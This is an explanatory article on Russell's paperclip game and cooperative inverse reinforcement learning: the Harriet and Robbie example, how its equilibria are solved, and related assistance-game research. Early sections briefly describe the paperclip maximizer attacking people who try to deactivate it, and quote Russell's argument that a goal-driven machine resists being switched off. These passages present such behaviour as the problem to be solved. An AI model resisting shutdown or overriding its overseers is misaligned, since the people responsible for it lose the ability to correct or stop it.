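# Stuart Russell's paperclip game: how Robbie learns what Harriet prefers

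## What the game is for, and its rules

The paperclip game is a two-move example in chapter 8 of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about how people might keep control of machines more capable than themselves. A woman called Harriet makes two items, each either a paperclip or a staple. A robot called Robbie watches her and then makes a much larger batch. Robbie's job is to make whatever is worth most to Harriet, but nobody has told him which item she prefers, so he has to work it out from the two she made. Harriet knows that he is watching.

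Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, presents the paperclip game as his first example of an assistance game, in which a human and a robot share one payoff, the human's, and only the human knows it at the start. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, included the same game with the same numbers three years earlier.

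Readers may already know the paperclip maximizer, a different thought experiment from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the version retold in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Russell's book, a human orders a very powerful AI to make paperclips. The AI bulldozes forests for more material and attacks anyone who tries to deactivate it, since deactivation would mean fewer paperclips. In Russell's game, Robbie can make at most 90 paperclips, and he will make none if he concludes that Harriet strongly prefers staples. The game is a very small model of Russell's remedy for the failure that worries him, which the maximizer illustrates.

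### A machine with the wrong objective

Most AI research follows what Russell calls the standard model, in which people give a machine an objective and the machine counts as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve it. Rohin Shah, who summarised Russell's book for the Alignment Newsletter, notes that other fields follow the same pattern. Statisticians minimise an expected loss and control engineers minimise a cost function, and in both cases someone has to write the function down first.

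If that person writes down the wrong thing, a more capable machine makes matters worse. Russell's usual illustration is King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold without thinking about his food or his family. In *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016), Russell describes a robot that "has some objective and pursues it brilliantly", though the objective is wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an everyday example from the textbook Russell wrote with Peter Norvig, in which designers reward a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again, indefinitely. It is working correctly, but its designers rewarded the act of cleaning when they wanted a clean floor.

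Russell doubts that people can solve the problem by switching the machine off when it goes wrong or by writing a better objective. A machine with almost any definite goal has a reason to stay switched on, because it cannot reach the goal if it is off. Shah quotes Russell's line that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell also argues that people may not be able to state their own values, so a safe design should not depend on their doing so.

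What he proposes instead is a machine built on three principles, which he sets out in chapter 7 of *Human Compatible* and restates on page 193:

1. The robot's only aim is to satisfy human preferences.
2. The robot does not know at first what those preferences are.
3. The robot learns about them from human behaviour.

The second principle is the unusual one, and Russell bases most of his safety case on it. A robot has something to gain from consulting people only if it is unsure of its objective. In an example from Slate Star Codex, an AI is told "Make paperclips!" and thinks this very probably means "turn this metal rod into paperclips", with a small chance that it means "turn the world into paperclips". It would ask before going ahead, because a wrong guess would take it further from what its owner wants.

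Under the third principle, an order counts as evidence in the same way as any other behaviour. Russell told Conn that what people ask for is evidence of what they want but is not "ground truth". A robot of this kind would have checked whether Midas meant to include his relatives in his wish. This requires some method for inferring what people want from what they do, and one such method already existed when Russell wrote.

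### Inverse reinforcement learning and its two faults

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward and the machine searches for the behaviour that earns the most of it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers what an agent is trying to achieve from its behaviour, assuming that the agent acts well and acts alone. Russell recalls in *Human Compatible* (pages 190–191) that the idea came from 1997, when he and two colleagues wanted to train a simulated insect to move like a real one. They got stuck because they had the behaviour of real insects but did not know what reward a fly or a cockroach was optimising.

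Russell's example of a human preference, on page 192, is about airline seats. Robbie starts with very little idea how much Harriet prefers the aisle to the window. Then the airline assigns her a window seat, and she accepts it without looking at the seat map. Robbie reasons that if she cared a great deal about the aisle, she would have checked whether an aisle seat was free, since she probably noticed which seat she had and probably wasn't in a hurry. He now thinks it considerably more likely that she is roughly indifferent, or even prefers the window. He hasn't ruled out that she likes the aisle, but he has shifted probability towards the preferences that best explain her behaviour.

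Inverse reinforcement learning has worked on real machines. Russell's most striking example is his colleague Pieter Abbeel's work on model helicopters. Replaying an expert pilot's control movements works badly because conditions are never quite the same twice. Abbeel's algorithm instead inferred the path the pilot was trying to fly and flew it better than the pilot did.

Russell nevertheless finds two faults in IRL as a way to build a helpful robot, and the paperclip game exists because of the second.

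The first concerns whose preference it is. In standard IRL the robot learns a reward function and then adopts it as its own. That suits a helicopter, which should aim to fly the loop the pilot wanted. But a household robot that watches its owner every morning should learn that the owner wants coffee without coming to want coffee itself. This is easy to fix, as Russell says (page 193). The robot attributes the preference to the human and keeps one fixed aim, which is to satisfy the human's preferences, whatever they turn out to be.

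The second fault is the assumption that the human acts alone. Russell imagines a robot in medical school that learns surgery by watching an expert. An IRL algorithm assumes that she operates in the usual best way, as if the robot were not in the room. But she wants the robot to learn, so she explains what she is doing, points out mistakes to avoid, such as cutting too deep or stitching too tightly, and describes what she would do if something went wrong. None of this would make sense if she were working alone. An algorithm that treats every action as a step towards the best operation would lose the most useful information available, because it would have to either infer that she values talking during surgery or treat the talk as error.

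Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same complaint using the example of a coffee machine. Making a cup efficiently while a robot watches is an inefficient way to teach it to make coffee. The person should also show the robot where the spare supplies are, and the robot should ask what the button with the steam symbol does, but standard IRL doesn't allow for teaching or questions of this kind.

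Relabelling alone does not fix this fault. If the human adapts to the robot's presence, she chooses her behaviour with the robot's interpretation in mind, and the robot has to take that into account when it interprets her. Game theory studies such situations, and it defines a "game" as any decision problem with more than one decision-maker. Russell therefore needed a game that was small enough to solve completely and that gave the human some reason to teach.

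### The rules

The full rules are on pages 194 to 196 of *Human Compatible*. Harriet moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. Robbie sees what she has made and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each, which ends the game.

Harriet has a value for a paperclip and a value for a staple, and the two always add up to $1. The restriction costs nothing, since only the ratio between the values affects what anyone should do, and it allows a single number to describe her preferences completely. Call that number θ (theta), her value for one paperclip in dollars. It lies between 0 and 1, and a staple is then worth 1 − θ. A pile of *p* paperclips and *q* staples is worth

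θ*p* + (1 − θ)*q*

to her. Russell's example has paperclips at 45¢ and staples at 55¢. Ten paperclips and 20 staples are then worth 10 × 45¢ + 20 × 55¢, which is $4.50 + $11.00 = $15.50. (No play of the game produces exactly those quantities. The example only shows the arithmetic.)

Harriet's payoff is the value of everything made, her own two items and Robbie's batch together. Robbie's payoff is the same sum. He gets nothing for paperclips or staples as such, which is how the game builds in the first principle. The six possible moves have these values:

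| Move | Value in dollars | Value if θ = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Harriet makes 2 paperclips | 2θ | $0.90 |
| Harriet makes 1 of each | 1 | $1.00 |
| Harriet makes 2 staples | 2(1 − θ) | $1.10 |
| Robbie makes 90 paperclips | 90θ | $40.50 |
| Robbie makes 50 of each | 50 | $50.00 |
| Robbie makes 90 staples | 90(1 − θ) | $49.50 |

Robbie's move determines almost all of the payoff. He makes 100 items if he splits the batch but only 90 if he specialises, so specialising is worth more only when Harriet's preference is strong enough to make up for the ten lost items. If Robbie knew θ, he would make only paperclips when it was above 5/9 (about 55.6¢), only staples when it was below 4/9 (about 44.4¢), and 50 of each in between.

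Robbie does not know θ. He starts with a prior, meaning his probabilities for θ before he sees what Harriet makes. Russell makes the prior uniform, so every value from 0¢ to $1 is equally likely. This expresses the second principle in numbers. The average of the prior is 50¢, so 90 paperclips are worth $45 in expectation, 90 staples are worth the same, and 50 of each are worth $50. If Robbie had to choose without watching Harriet, he would make 50 of each.

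That calculation uses only Robbie's average estimate of θ, because the value of every batch is linear in θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that once a robot is acting on its own, with no more to learn, it does best by behaving as though θ equaled its average estimate.

### What each player needs to know about the other

Robbie watches Harriet's choice, as the third principle requires, and his probabilities for θ afterwards are his posterior. To compute it he needs to know her strategy, the rule that tells her what to make for each value of θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work through one possible rule, in which Harriet makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, one of each when it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips when it is higher. If Robbie sees two staples, he can rule out every value of θ from 1/3 upwards. He considered all values equally likely before, so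 those that remain are still equally likely. His posterior is uniform between 0 and 1/3, with an average of 1/6, or about 17¢ for a paperclip.

With θ at 1/6 on average, 90 staples are worth $75 in expectation, 50 of each are worth $50, and 90 paperclips are worth $15, so he makes 90 staples. By the same reasoning, he makes 90 paperclips if he sees two paperclips. If he sees one of each, his average stays at 50¢ and he makes 50 of each. These three choices form Robbie's strategy, which is his best response to this particular Harriet, meaning the strategy that earns the most given what the other player does.

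Harriet can also look for a best response, and the rule of thirds is not one. Suppose a paperclip is worth 35¢ to her. Under the rule, she makes one of each, Robbie responds with 50 of each, and the total is $51. If she made two staples instead, worth $1.30, Robbie would respond with 90 staples worth $58.50, for a total of $59.80. Because she would do better by breaking the rule, the pair of strategies is not an equilibrium, which is a pair in which neither player gains by changing only their own strategy. The concept comes from the mathematician John Nash, and Russell relies on it to solve the game.

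Once Harriet breaks the rule, Robbie's calculation is out of date. He took two staples to mean a value below 1/3 of a dollar, but they can now also mean a value of 35¢. He has to recalculate his posterior, and if his responses change, Harriet has to reconsider her choices.

Russell introduces the same difficulty on page 195 of *Human Compatible*, using the case where Harriet values paperclips at 45¢. By herself, she would make two staples, worth $1.10. When Robbie is watching, the extra ten cents over making one of each matters far less than the batch he will produce next, which depends on what he infers from her two items. Robbie needs to know how she chooses in order to interpret the items, and Harriet needs to know how he will interpret them in order to choose well.

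## How Harriet teaches and Robbie infers

### Solving the game step by step

Russell resolves this circularity with a procedure called iterated best response, described in note 12 on page 316 of *Human Compatible*. It starts with any strategy for Harriet, finds Robbie's best response to it, then finds Harriet's best response to Robbie's strategy, and repeats. If a round leaves both strategies unchanged, they form an equilibrium.

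Russell begins with the greedy strategy, in which Harriet makes whatever has the most immediate value to her, as if Robbie were not there. She makes two paperclips if θ is above 50¢, two staples if it is below, and one of each if it is exactly 50¢.

Suppose a greedy Harriet makes two paperclips while Robbie watches. He can rule out every paperclip value below 50¢, so his posterior is uniform from 50¢ to $1, with an average of 75¢. At that average, 90 paperclips are worth $67.50, 50 of each are worth $50, and 90 staples are worth $22.50, so he makes 90 paperclips. By the same argument, he makes 90 staples if he sees two staples. If he sees one of each, only a value of exactly 50¢ fits, and he makes 50 of each.

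Harriet can predict all three replies, which changes her problem. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis, describes her as choosing between three totals: 92 staples, 51 of each, or 92 paperclips. They are worth 92(1 − θ), 51 and 92θ dollars to her. She is indifferent between the staples and the even split when

92(1 − θ) = 51, so θ = 41/92, or about 44.6¢,

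and between the even split and the paperclips when

92θ = 51, so θ = 51/92, or about 55.4¢.

Her best response is therefore to make two staples below 44.6¢, two paperclips above 55.4¢, and one of each in between.

Robbie now recalculates. If Harriet makes two staples, he infers that θ is between 0 and 44.6¢, with an average of 22.3¢, so 90 staples are worth about $69.95 in expectation. If she makes one of each, he infers that θ is between 44.6¢ and 55.4¢, with an average of 50¢, so he still makes 50 of each. All three of his replies are the same as before, even though his beliefs have shifted. Harriet therefore has no reason to change her strategy again, and the procedure has reached an equilibrium.

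When paperclips are worth 45¢ and staples 55¢, a greedy Harriet makes two staples, worth $1.10. Robbie then makes 90 staples, worth $49.50, for a total of $50.60. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth $1.00, which is 10¢ less, but Robbie makes 50 of each, worth $50.00, which is 50¢ more, and the total rises to $51.00.

The gain grows as Harriet gets closer to indifference. In slides from a talk by Russell, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), a paperclip is worth 49¢. Greedy play earns $46.92 and making one of each earns $51.00, so Harriet gains $4.08 by sacrificing 2¢. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the same value of θ to show that greedy demonstration is not always her best response.

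Russell describes this as Harriet teaching Robbie through a simple code. She makes an item she likes slightly less, because of how Robbie will respond to it. Nobody tells her to teach, and her payoff includes no reward for being informative.

### How much the teaching is worth

Robbie gains from watching Harriet even if she makes no effort to inform him, so the value of his inference is worth separating from the value of her teaching. Neither Russell nor Hadfield-Menell gives the figures below. They follow from the rules, by averaging the shared payoff over all possible values of θ.

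| How the two play | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Harriet is greedy, Robbie learns nothing and makes 50 of each | $51.50 |
| Harriet is greedy, Robbie infers what he can | $69.00 |
| Harriet teaches, Robbie infers (the equilibrium above) | $69.27 |
| Robbie knows θ from the start | $69.28 |

Greedy Harriet and Robbie together produce 92 of whichever item she prefers, and that item is worth 75¢ on average, which gives the $69.00.

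Almost all of the improvement comes from inference, which adds $17.50, while teaching adds about 27¢. Harriet departs from greedy play only when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, which happens about 11 percent of the time. Within that range, her gain is $5.00 when θ is 50¢ and falls to zero at the two thresholds, so it averages $2.50. Averaged over all values of θ, the gain is about 27¢.

Teaching can matter more with different quantities, and Russell remarks in note 11 that he picked these just to make the game interesting. If Robbie could make 60 of each instead of 50, with all else unchanged, Harriet would make one of each whenever θ was between 33.7¢ and 66.3¢, about a third of the time. Inference would add $7.50 to what Robbie could earn by ignoring her, and teaching would add another $2.45. Teaching matters more when the middle option is good and a greedy Harriet would hardly ever point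 to it.

### Does Robbie act as if he knew θ?

On pages 195 and 196, Russell makes three claims about the solution that are worth checking against the arithmetic. One is that Robbie never learns Harriet's preferences exactly but still "acts just as he would if he did know her preferences exactly."

This is very nearly true. A fully informed Robbie would switch batches at θ = 4/9 and θ = 5/9. Harriet's thresholds are slightly different (41/92 and 51/92) because her comparison includes the two items she makes herself. When θ lies between 4/9 and 41/92, or between 51/92 and 5/9, Robbie specialises, although he would have split the batch if he had known θ. These two ranges contain 0.24 percent of the prior.

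When θ is 44.5¢, which falls in the lower sliver, Harriet makes two staples and Robbie makes 90 more, worth $49.95. If he had known θ, he would have made 50 paperclips and 50 staples, worth $50.00, so he falls 5¢ short. The shortfall never exceeds 11¢ in either sliver.

Most of the remaining gap between $69.27 and $69.28 comes instead from what Harriet gives up when she makes one of each, such as 10¢ at θ = 45¢. If Robbie already knew her preferences, she could make two of her favourite item every time and he would still choose correctly.

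### Would an ordinary learner understand the code?

Russell also says that a single-agent IRL algorithm "wouldn't understand this code." This is right as a claim about the algorithm's beliefs. The algorithm assumes Harriet is greedy, and a greedy Harriet makes one of each only when she is exactly indifferent. If she values paperclips at 45¢ and makes one of each to teach, the algorithm wrongly becomes certain that she values them at 50¢.

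The misreading doesn't change what the robot makes, though. A robot that is certain θ is 50¢ makes 50 of each, and so does the Robbie who correctly believes that θ is between 44.6¢ and 55.4¢. After Harriet makes two paperclips, the IRL robot puts the average value of a paperclip at 75¢ and Robbie puts it at 77.7¢, and both make 90 paperclips. The IRL robot's strategy is the one Robbie adopted in the first round of Russell's procedure and never changed, so it earns the same $69.27 when paired with a teaching Harriet.

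The paperclip game shows why Harriet should teach, but it is a poor demonstration that Robbie needs anything beyond IRL to benefit. A longer game could expose the error. A robot that is certain that θ is 50¢ has given every other value a probability of zero, and by the rules of probability no later evidence can raise that probability. If the robot had to make a second decision that depended on whether θ was 45¢ or 50¢, it could get that decision wrong however much longer it watched Harriet.

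### Is there only one equilibrium?

The remaining claim is the one that fails. Russell writes that "there is only one equilibrium solution" to the game. There are several.

Consider a reversed code, in which two paperclips mean "make staples" and two staples mean "make paperclips". One of each still means "make 50 of each". If Robbie replies in this way, Harriet's choices lead to the following totals:

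| Harriet makes | Robbie replies with | Total value in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips | 90 staples | 2θ + 90(1 − θ) = 90 − 88θ |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| 2 staples | 90 paperclips | 2(1 − θ) + 90θ = 2 + 88θ |

Making two paperclips is worth more to Harriet than making one of each when 90 − 88θ is greater than 51, so when θ is below 39/88, or 44.3¢. Making two staples is worth more than one of each when 2 + 88θ is greater than 51, so when θ is above 49/88, or 55.7¢. Her best response is therefore to make two paperclips when she strongly prefers staples, two staples when she strongly prefers paperclips, and one of each in between. This feels perverse, but she will gladly make the items she values less to get the batch she wants, because her own two items are worth at most $2 and Robbie's batch can be worth $90.

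Robbie has no reason to change either. When he sees two paperclips from this Harriet, he infers that θ is between 0 and 44.3¢, with an average of 22.2¢. Ninety staples are then worth about $70.06, far more than either alternative, so he makes staples. By the same reasoning, he makes paperclips when he sees two staples, and his average stays at 50¢ when he sees one of each. The reversed code is therefore an equilibrium. Its average payoff is $68.28, 99¢ less than under the natural code, because Harriet makes two of the item she likes less whenever her preference is strong.

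In another kind of equilibrium, Harriet uses only two of the three signals. If Robbie would answer one of each with 90 paperclips, Harriet has no reason to make that move. When θ is above 50¢ she does better with two paperclips, which get the same reply, and when it is below 50¢ she does better with two staples. Her best response is therefore to play greedily. Robbie then practically never sees one of each, so he gains nothing by changing his reply to it. The pair earns $69.00 on average, and neither player can improve on that alone, although both would be better off if he changed his reply and she started using the signal.

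Some stranger codes also pass the test. In one, one paperclip and one staple together mean "make 90 staples", and two staples mean "make 50 of each".

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues are more careful than the book. They accurately call the solution with thresholds at 41/92 and 51/92 the "optimal equilibrium", meaning the one with the highest average payoff. They acknowledge in a footnote that some games have several optimal pairs of strategies, and leave the resulting coordination problem to later work.

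In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell proves that an equilibrium in games like the paperclip game need not be the best one available. His example is a small grid world in which a person demonstrates a route to a target. The training map has no lava, but the robot will later have to decide whether to enter a map that does, and the person is equally likely to like or dislike lava. Several routes to the target are equally good. If the person picks among them at random and the robot ignores her choice, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. They would do better together if she used one route to signal that she likes lava and another to signal that she dislikes it, and the robot interpreted her choice that way. She would lose nothing by doing this, since the routes are equally good. He adds that it is easy to construct two optimal solutions in which the robot interprets the same behaviour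 in opposite ways.

### Settling on the same code

Iterated best response finds an equilibrium but doesn't show that it is the only one, and which one it finds can depend on Harriet's starting strategy. Russell's note allows any starting strategy. If Harriet starts by making two of the item she likes less, Robbie learns to answer paperclips with staples. Harriet then adjusts her thresholds to 39/88 and 49/88, and the procedure stops with the code still reversed.

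Russell's greedy start leads to the natural code because it ties each signal to what the items are worth to Harriet. A Harriet who had never heard of Robbie would make paperclips if she liked paperclips, so Robbie can interpret her behaviour even before she tries to teach him. Her best response then changes what she makes only when her preference is near the middle. If she starts with the rule of thirds instead of greedy play, Robbie gives the same three replies and they reach the same equilibrium.

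Many signals have no such anchor. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, a 2017 paper on the same family of games, gives the example of a person who presses a red button to ask a robot for a red object, or a blue button for a blue one. The opposite convention would be just as stable, but according to the paper, people tend to converge on whichever convention stands out, known as a focal point. Matching colours stand out in the button example, as the natural code does in the paperclip game, where it also yields a higher reward than the alternatives.

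Robbie can rule out the two-signal equilibrium by reasoning alone. Suppose he expects greedy play but sees Harriet make one of each. If θ were above 55.4¢, she could already get 92 paperclips by playing greedily, and no reply to one of each would leave her better off. The same holds for staples if θ were below 44.6¢. Harriet could hope to gain from the move only if θ were between those values, so Robbie should conclude that it is and make 50 of each. If he would respond that way, she has a reason to use the signal. This argument does not rule out the reversed code, because Harriet already uses all three signals there and Robbie interprets each one correctly.

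The players need some shared understanding from outside the equilibrium analysis to rule out the reversed code. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an optimal pair of strategies as the best the two can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ. In the paperclip game, that means Harriet and Robbie must both treat her choice of paperclips as a sign that she likes them, and each must expect the other to do so.

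If Harriet follows the natural code and Robbie reads it in reverse, the average payoff falls to $24.80, less than half of what he would earn by ignoring her. In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Hadfield-Menell said that an arbitrary code between a person and a machine can carry a great deal of information but is "incredibly brittle", and that there is no limit to how badly the machine can perform if it decodes the signals wrongly. He considered plain imitation less informative but much more robust, because it relies only on people doing roughly what they want.

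By that standard the natural code is fairly safe. It agrees with greedy play about 89 percent of the time, and Robbie gives the same replies whether he expects Harriet to be greedy or to teach. They average $69.27 if she teaches and $69.00 if she doesn't. She needs to anticipate his replies to earn the extra 27¢, but he doesn't need to know that she is anticipating them.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) examines what happens when a human adapts once to a robot's reading of her and the robot then adapts once to the human. In general, one round need not produce an optimal pair of strategies. The paper proves that it does in games where the human can signal any goal without giving anything up. The paperclip game isn't one of these, since Harriet pays up to 11¢ for her signal. One round is enough here partly by luck, because Robbie's average estimates move by only a few cents when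 she starts to teach, and none of them crosses a point at which he would choose a different batch.

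## The general theory: cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

In a 2016 paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the paperclip game to illustrate a much larger family of games, which they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). These games can run for any number of moves, and both players can act throughout. Researchers have since mostly called them assistance games, although Hadfield-Menell told Filan that he regards CIRL as only the simplest kind of assistance game. A realistic one would include many people, and their preferences would change.

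An earlier model by Alan Fern and colleagues also had an assistant that helped with a goal it could not see, but the model treated the human as part of the environment. In CIRL, the human is a player who can take the robot's learning into account, which gives her a reason to teach.

### The parts of a CIRL game

CIRL extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of planning in AI. In a Markov decision process, one agent observes the state of the world and takes an action, which earns a reward and leads to a new state. CIRL adds a second agent, who earns the same reward but does not know the number θ that determines it. A CIRL game has eight parts:

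| Part | Meaning | In the paperclip game |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | The possible states of the world | How many paperclips and staples exist, and which round it is |
| *A*ᴴ | Harriet's actions | 2 paperclips, 1 of each, or 2 staples |
| *A*ᴿ | Robbie's actions | 90 paperclips, 50 of each, or 90 staples |
| *T* | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | New items join the pile and the round advances, with no chance involved |
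| Θ | The possible values of θ | Every number from 0 to 1 |
| *R* | The reward both players receive | θ*p* + (1 − θ)*q* for the *p* paperclips and *q* staples just made |
| *P*₀ | The prior over starting states and θ | No items yet, and every θ equally likely |
| γ | A discount between 0 and 1 on later rewards | 1, so Robbie's batch counts in full |

At the start, chance picks a state and a value of θ according to *P*₀. Both players know *P*₀, but only Harriet sees θ. At each step they observe the state, act, see each other's actions and receive the same reward. If the rewards are *r*₀, *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, the total is

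*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

and the best pair of strategies is the one with the highest expected total. A strategy may depend on everything the player has seen so far. As in the paperclip game, neither teaching nor learning earns a reward of its own.

The paperclip game belongs to a subclass that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call apprenticeship games. These have a learning phase, in which the robot can learn from the human, and a deployment phase, in which it acts alone. In the paperclip game, each phase lasts one move, and Robbie can only watch during the first. Other apprenticeship games let the robot act during the learning phase, so it can ask questions or try things out.

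### One planner instead of two

Finding the best strategies for two cooperating players who know different things is very hard in general, because each player has to consider everything the other might have seen. The best general algorithms take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. CIRL games are easier because the only private information is θ, which Harriet learns at the start. After that, both players see the same events.

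Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn the two-player problem into a problem for one imaginary coordinator that sees only what both players see. Before each move, the coordinator gives Harriet a rule that covers every possible θ, such as "make two staples if θ is below 44.6¢, two paperclips if it is above 55.4¢, and one of each in between". Harriet applies the rule to her own θ. The coordinator sees what she makes, updates its probabilities for θ and tells Robbie which batch to produce.

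The coordinator is a single agent that cannot see the whole state, so it faces a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ. Every pair of strategies in the original game has a matching plan for the coordinator that earns the same total, so finding the best plan also gives the best pair of strategies.

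Robbie therefore needs to remember only his current belief about θ. If he had watched Harriet make a thousand items, he could throw away the record and keep the posterior without losing anything. But the coordinator's plan assumes that both players follow it, which the paper calls "clearly infeasible in reality" when one of them is a person.

### When Robbie can act on the average

Once Robbie is acting alone with nothing more to learn, he needs only his average estimate of θ. That is why he acted as if θ were 1/6 after Harriet made two staples under the rule of thirds. In games where the reward is not linear in θ, the robot should average the possible reward functions instead of θ.

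This shortcut fails if Robbie can still learn something about θ. Suppose he could ask Harriet for its exact value before choosing a batch. With a uniform prior, his average for θ is 50¢, and the best he can do without asking is to make 50 of each, worth $50. If he asks first, he can pick the right batch every time, which raises the average value to $67.78, a gain of $17.78. A robot that treated 50¢ as the true value would see no point in asking.

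### Expert demonstrations and better ones

In their 2016 paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the paperclip game to prove that greedy play, which they call demonstration by expert, is not always the best response to a robot that relies on IRL. One example can't show how often teaching helps or by how much, and in the paperclip game teaching adds only about 27¢. They therefore simulated a larger problem, in which a simulated human steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the available time. They then put the robot at a random position and left it to collect as much reward as it could.

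The reward at each square depended on the square's distance from certain landmarks, whose positions both players knew. Each landmark had a weight between −1 and 1, and only the human knew the weights. The experimenters drew 500 random settings of the weights and ran the test with 3 landmarks and with 10.

In the expert condition, the human took the path that earned the most reward. In the instructive condition, she chose the path with the highest value of

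(reward along the path) − η × (mismatch)².

The mismatch compares the time spent near each landmark on the path with the time the robot would expect someone with her weights to spend there. η sets how much reward she will give up to reduce the mismatch. Choosing a path this way approximates her best response to a robot that learns by matching those times.

In the paper's illustrated example, the expert went straight to the best spot on the map and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond that spot's location. The instructive human visited both high-reward areas, and the robot's estimate of the rewards was much more accurate.

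The experimenters measured the reward the robot lost by not knowing the true weights, the difference between its inferred rewards and the real ones, and the difference between the behaviours those two sets of rewards implied. Instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures, with either number of landmarks (F > 962 and p < .0001 throughout). No people took part, and the simulated teacher knew which learning algorithm the robot was running. The experiment therefore shows how much a well-informed teacher can gain, but it didn't test whether people teach this way.

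A follow-up varied how competent the robot expected the human to be. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing from watching the human. A robot that expected perfect behaviour also did badly, because many different weights lead to the same perfect path, so the path couldn't show which weights were hers. The robot lost least when it expected her to be moderately noisy. The paperclip game has a small version of this effect. If Harriet makes one of each, a Robbie who expects flawless greedy play concludes that she values a paperclip at exactly 50¢, whereas a Robbie who allows for small errors concludes that the value is somewhere around 50¢, which is nearer the truth.

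### Why exact solutions are hard

The coordinator's problem is simpler than the two-player one but still large, because the coordinator has to choose among all the rules it could give Harriet. If θ could take only whole-cent values from 0¢ to $1, Harriet would have three options at each of 101 values, which makes 3¹⁰¹ possible rules, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. The paperclip game can be solved by hand only because its payoffs are so orderly that two thresholds describe the best rule.

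Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid searching through the rules. Once Robbie's replies are fixed, Harriet can work out her best move for each value of θ separately, because she has full information. In the whole-cent version she compares three totals at each of 101 values, which takes 303 sums.

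Robbie has only 27 possible plans, because he has three replies to each of three signals. The coordinator can try all 27, work out Harriet's best response to each, and keep the plan with the highest average payoff. This selects the natural code. Unlike Russell's iterated best response, this search cannot stop at the reversed code, because it compares every plan.

Malik and colleagues proved that their method always finds the best pair, and they tested it on a cooking game. The human wants either a sandwich (two bread and one meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat and two tomatoes), and cannot tell the robot which. At each step, the human and the robot each add one ingredient or do nothing, and they score only if they complete the right dish. With three possible recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the standard method ran out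 of memory, while the new one handled six in about a third of a second.

In some solutions, the human's teaching is more striking than Harriet's. A human who wants soup starts with tomatoes, the one ingredient the sandwich doesn't use, while one who wants a sandwich does nothing on her first move. Waiting wastes a move, but the robot can infer that she wants a sandwich because she would have reached for the tomatoes if she had wanted soup. In tests with three ingredients, the best pair always made the right dish. When the human cooked as if alone and the robot used IRL, the pair failed up to half the time. Teaching helps far more here than in the paperclip game.

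Even so, planning over beliefs remains too slow for most problems. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* instead looks for games that are easy to solve. When the human can signal any goal without losing reward, the robot can plan on the correct assumption that its uncertainty will vanish after one step.

In the paper's example, a person and a robot take turns building one of two shapes out of blocks. After they have stacked two blocks, the next one has to go at the side for the shape she wants, but it can go at the side or on top for the other shape. A robot using IRL reasons that a side placement is twice as likely if she wants the first shape, so seeing one doubles the odds of that shape. If the robot initially gave that shape a probability below 1/3, the probability is still below 1/2 after her move, and the robot builds the wrong shape whatever she does. A robot that expects her to teach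 reasons that she would have placed the block on top if she had wanted the other shape, so it builds the right one. In the paperclip game, though, the IRL robot's misreading did no harm.

### From two items to whole houses

All of these games have few possible goals. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell, used a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. An assistant helps a person build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions with ten types of block. Only the person can see the blueprint. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns them both a point, and each incorrect one loses them both a point.

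The researchers first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that learns by trial and error, but even after careful tuning, the best PPO assistant built only about 7 percent of the house. The shared reward depended on the human's actions as well as the assistant's, and an assistant that didn't know the goal usually lost points by placing blocks, so it learned to build little or nothing.

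AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by searching ahead through possible moves. AlphaZero can search because it is given the rules and the score, but the assistant isn't given what the human will do next or what she is trying to build. AssistanceZero therefore uses a neural network trained to predict both from the history of play, and bases its search on those predictions. In the same simulated test, AssistanceZero built 27 percent of the house and reduced the human's block placements and removals from 200 to 158.

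The method also needs a model of the human to train against. The researchers recorded five people building houses, trained a network to imitate them and added some planning, so that the simulated builder worked at about the speed of a real one. They then held this model fixed and trained the assistant to respond to it, just as Robbie finds his best response to a given Harriet in the paperclip game. They did not then calculate how Harriet should adapt to the new Robbie, so AssistanceZero does not compute the best pair of strategies.

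Sixteen people then tried the assistant. Each built the same house five times. The first was for practice, and the other four were, in random order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant that imitated recorded human helpers. They rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving AssistanceZero an average of 3.1, the imitating assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the others like them.

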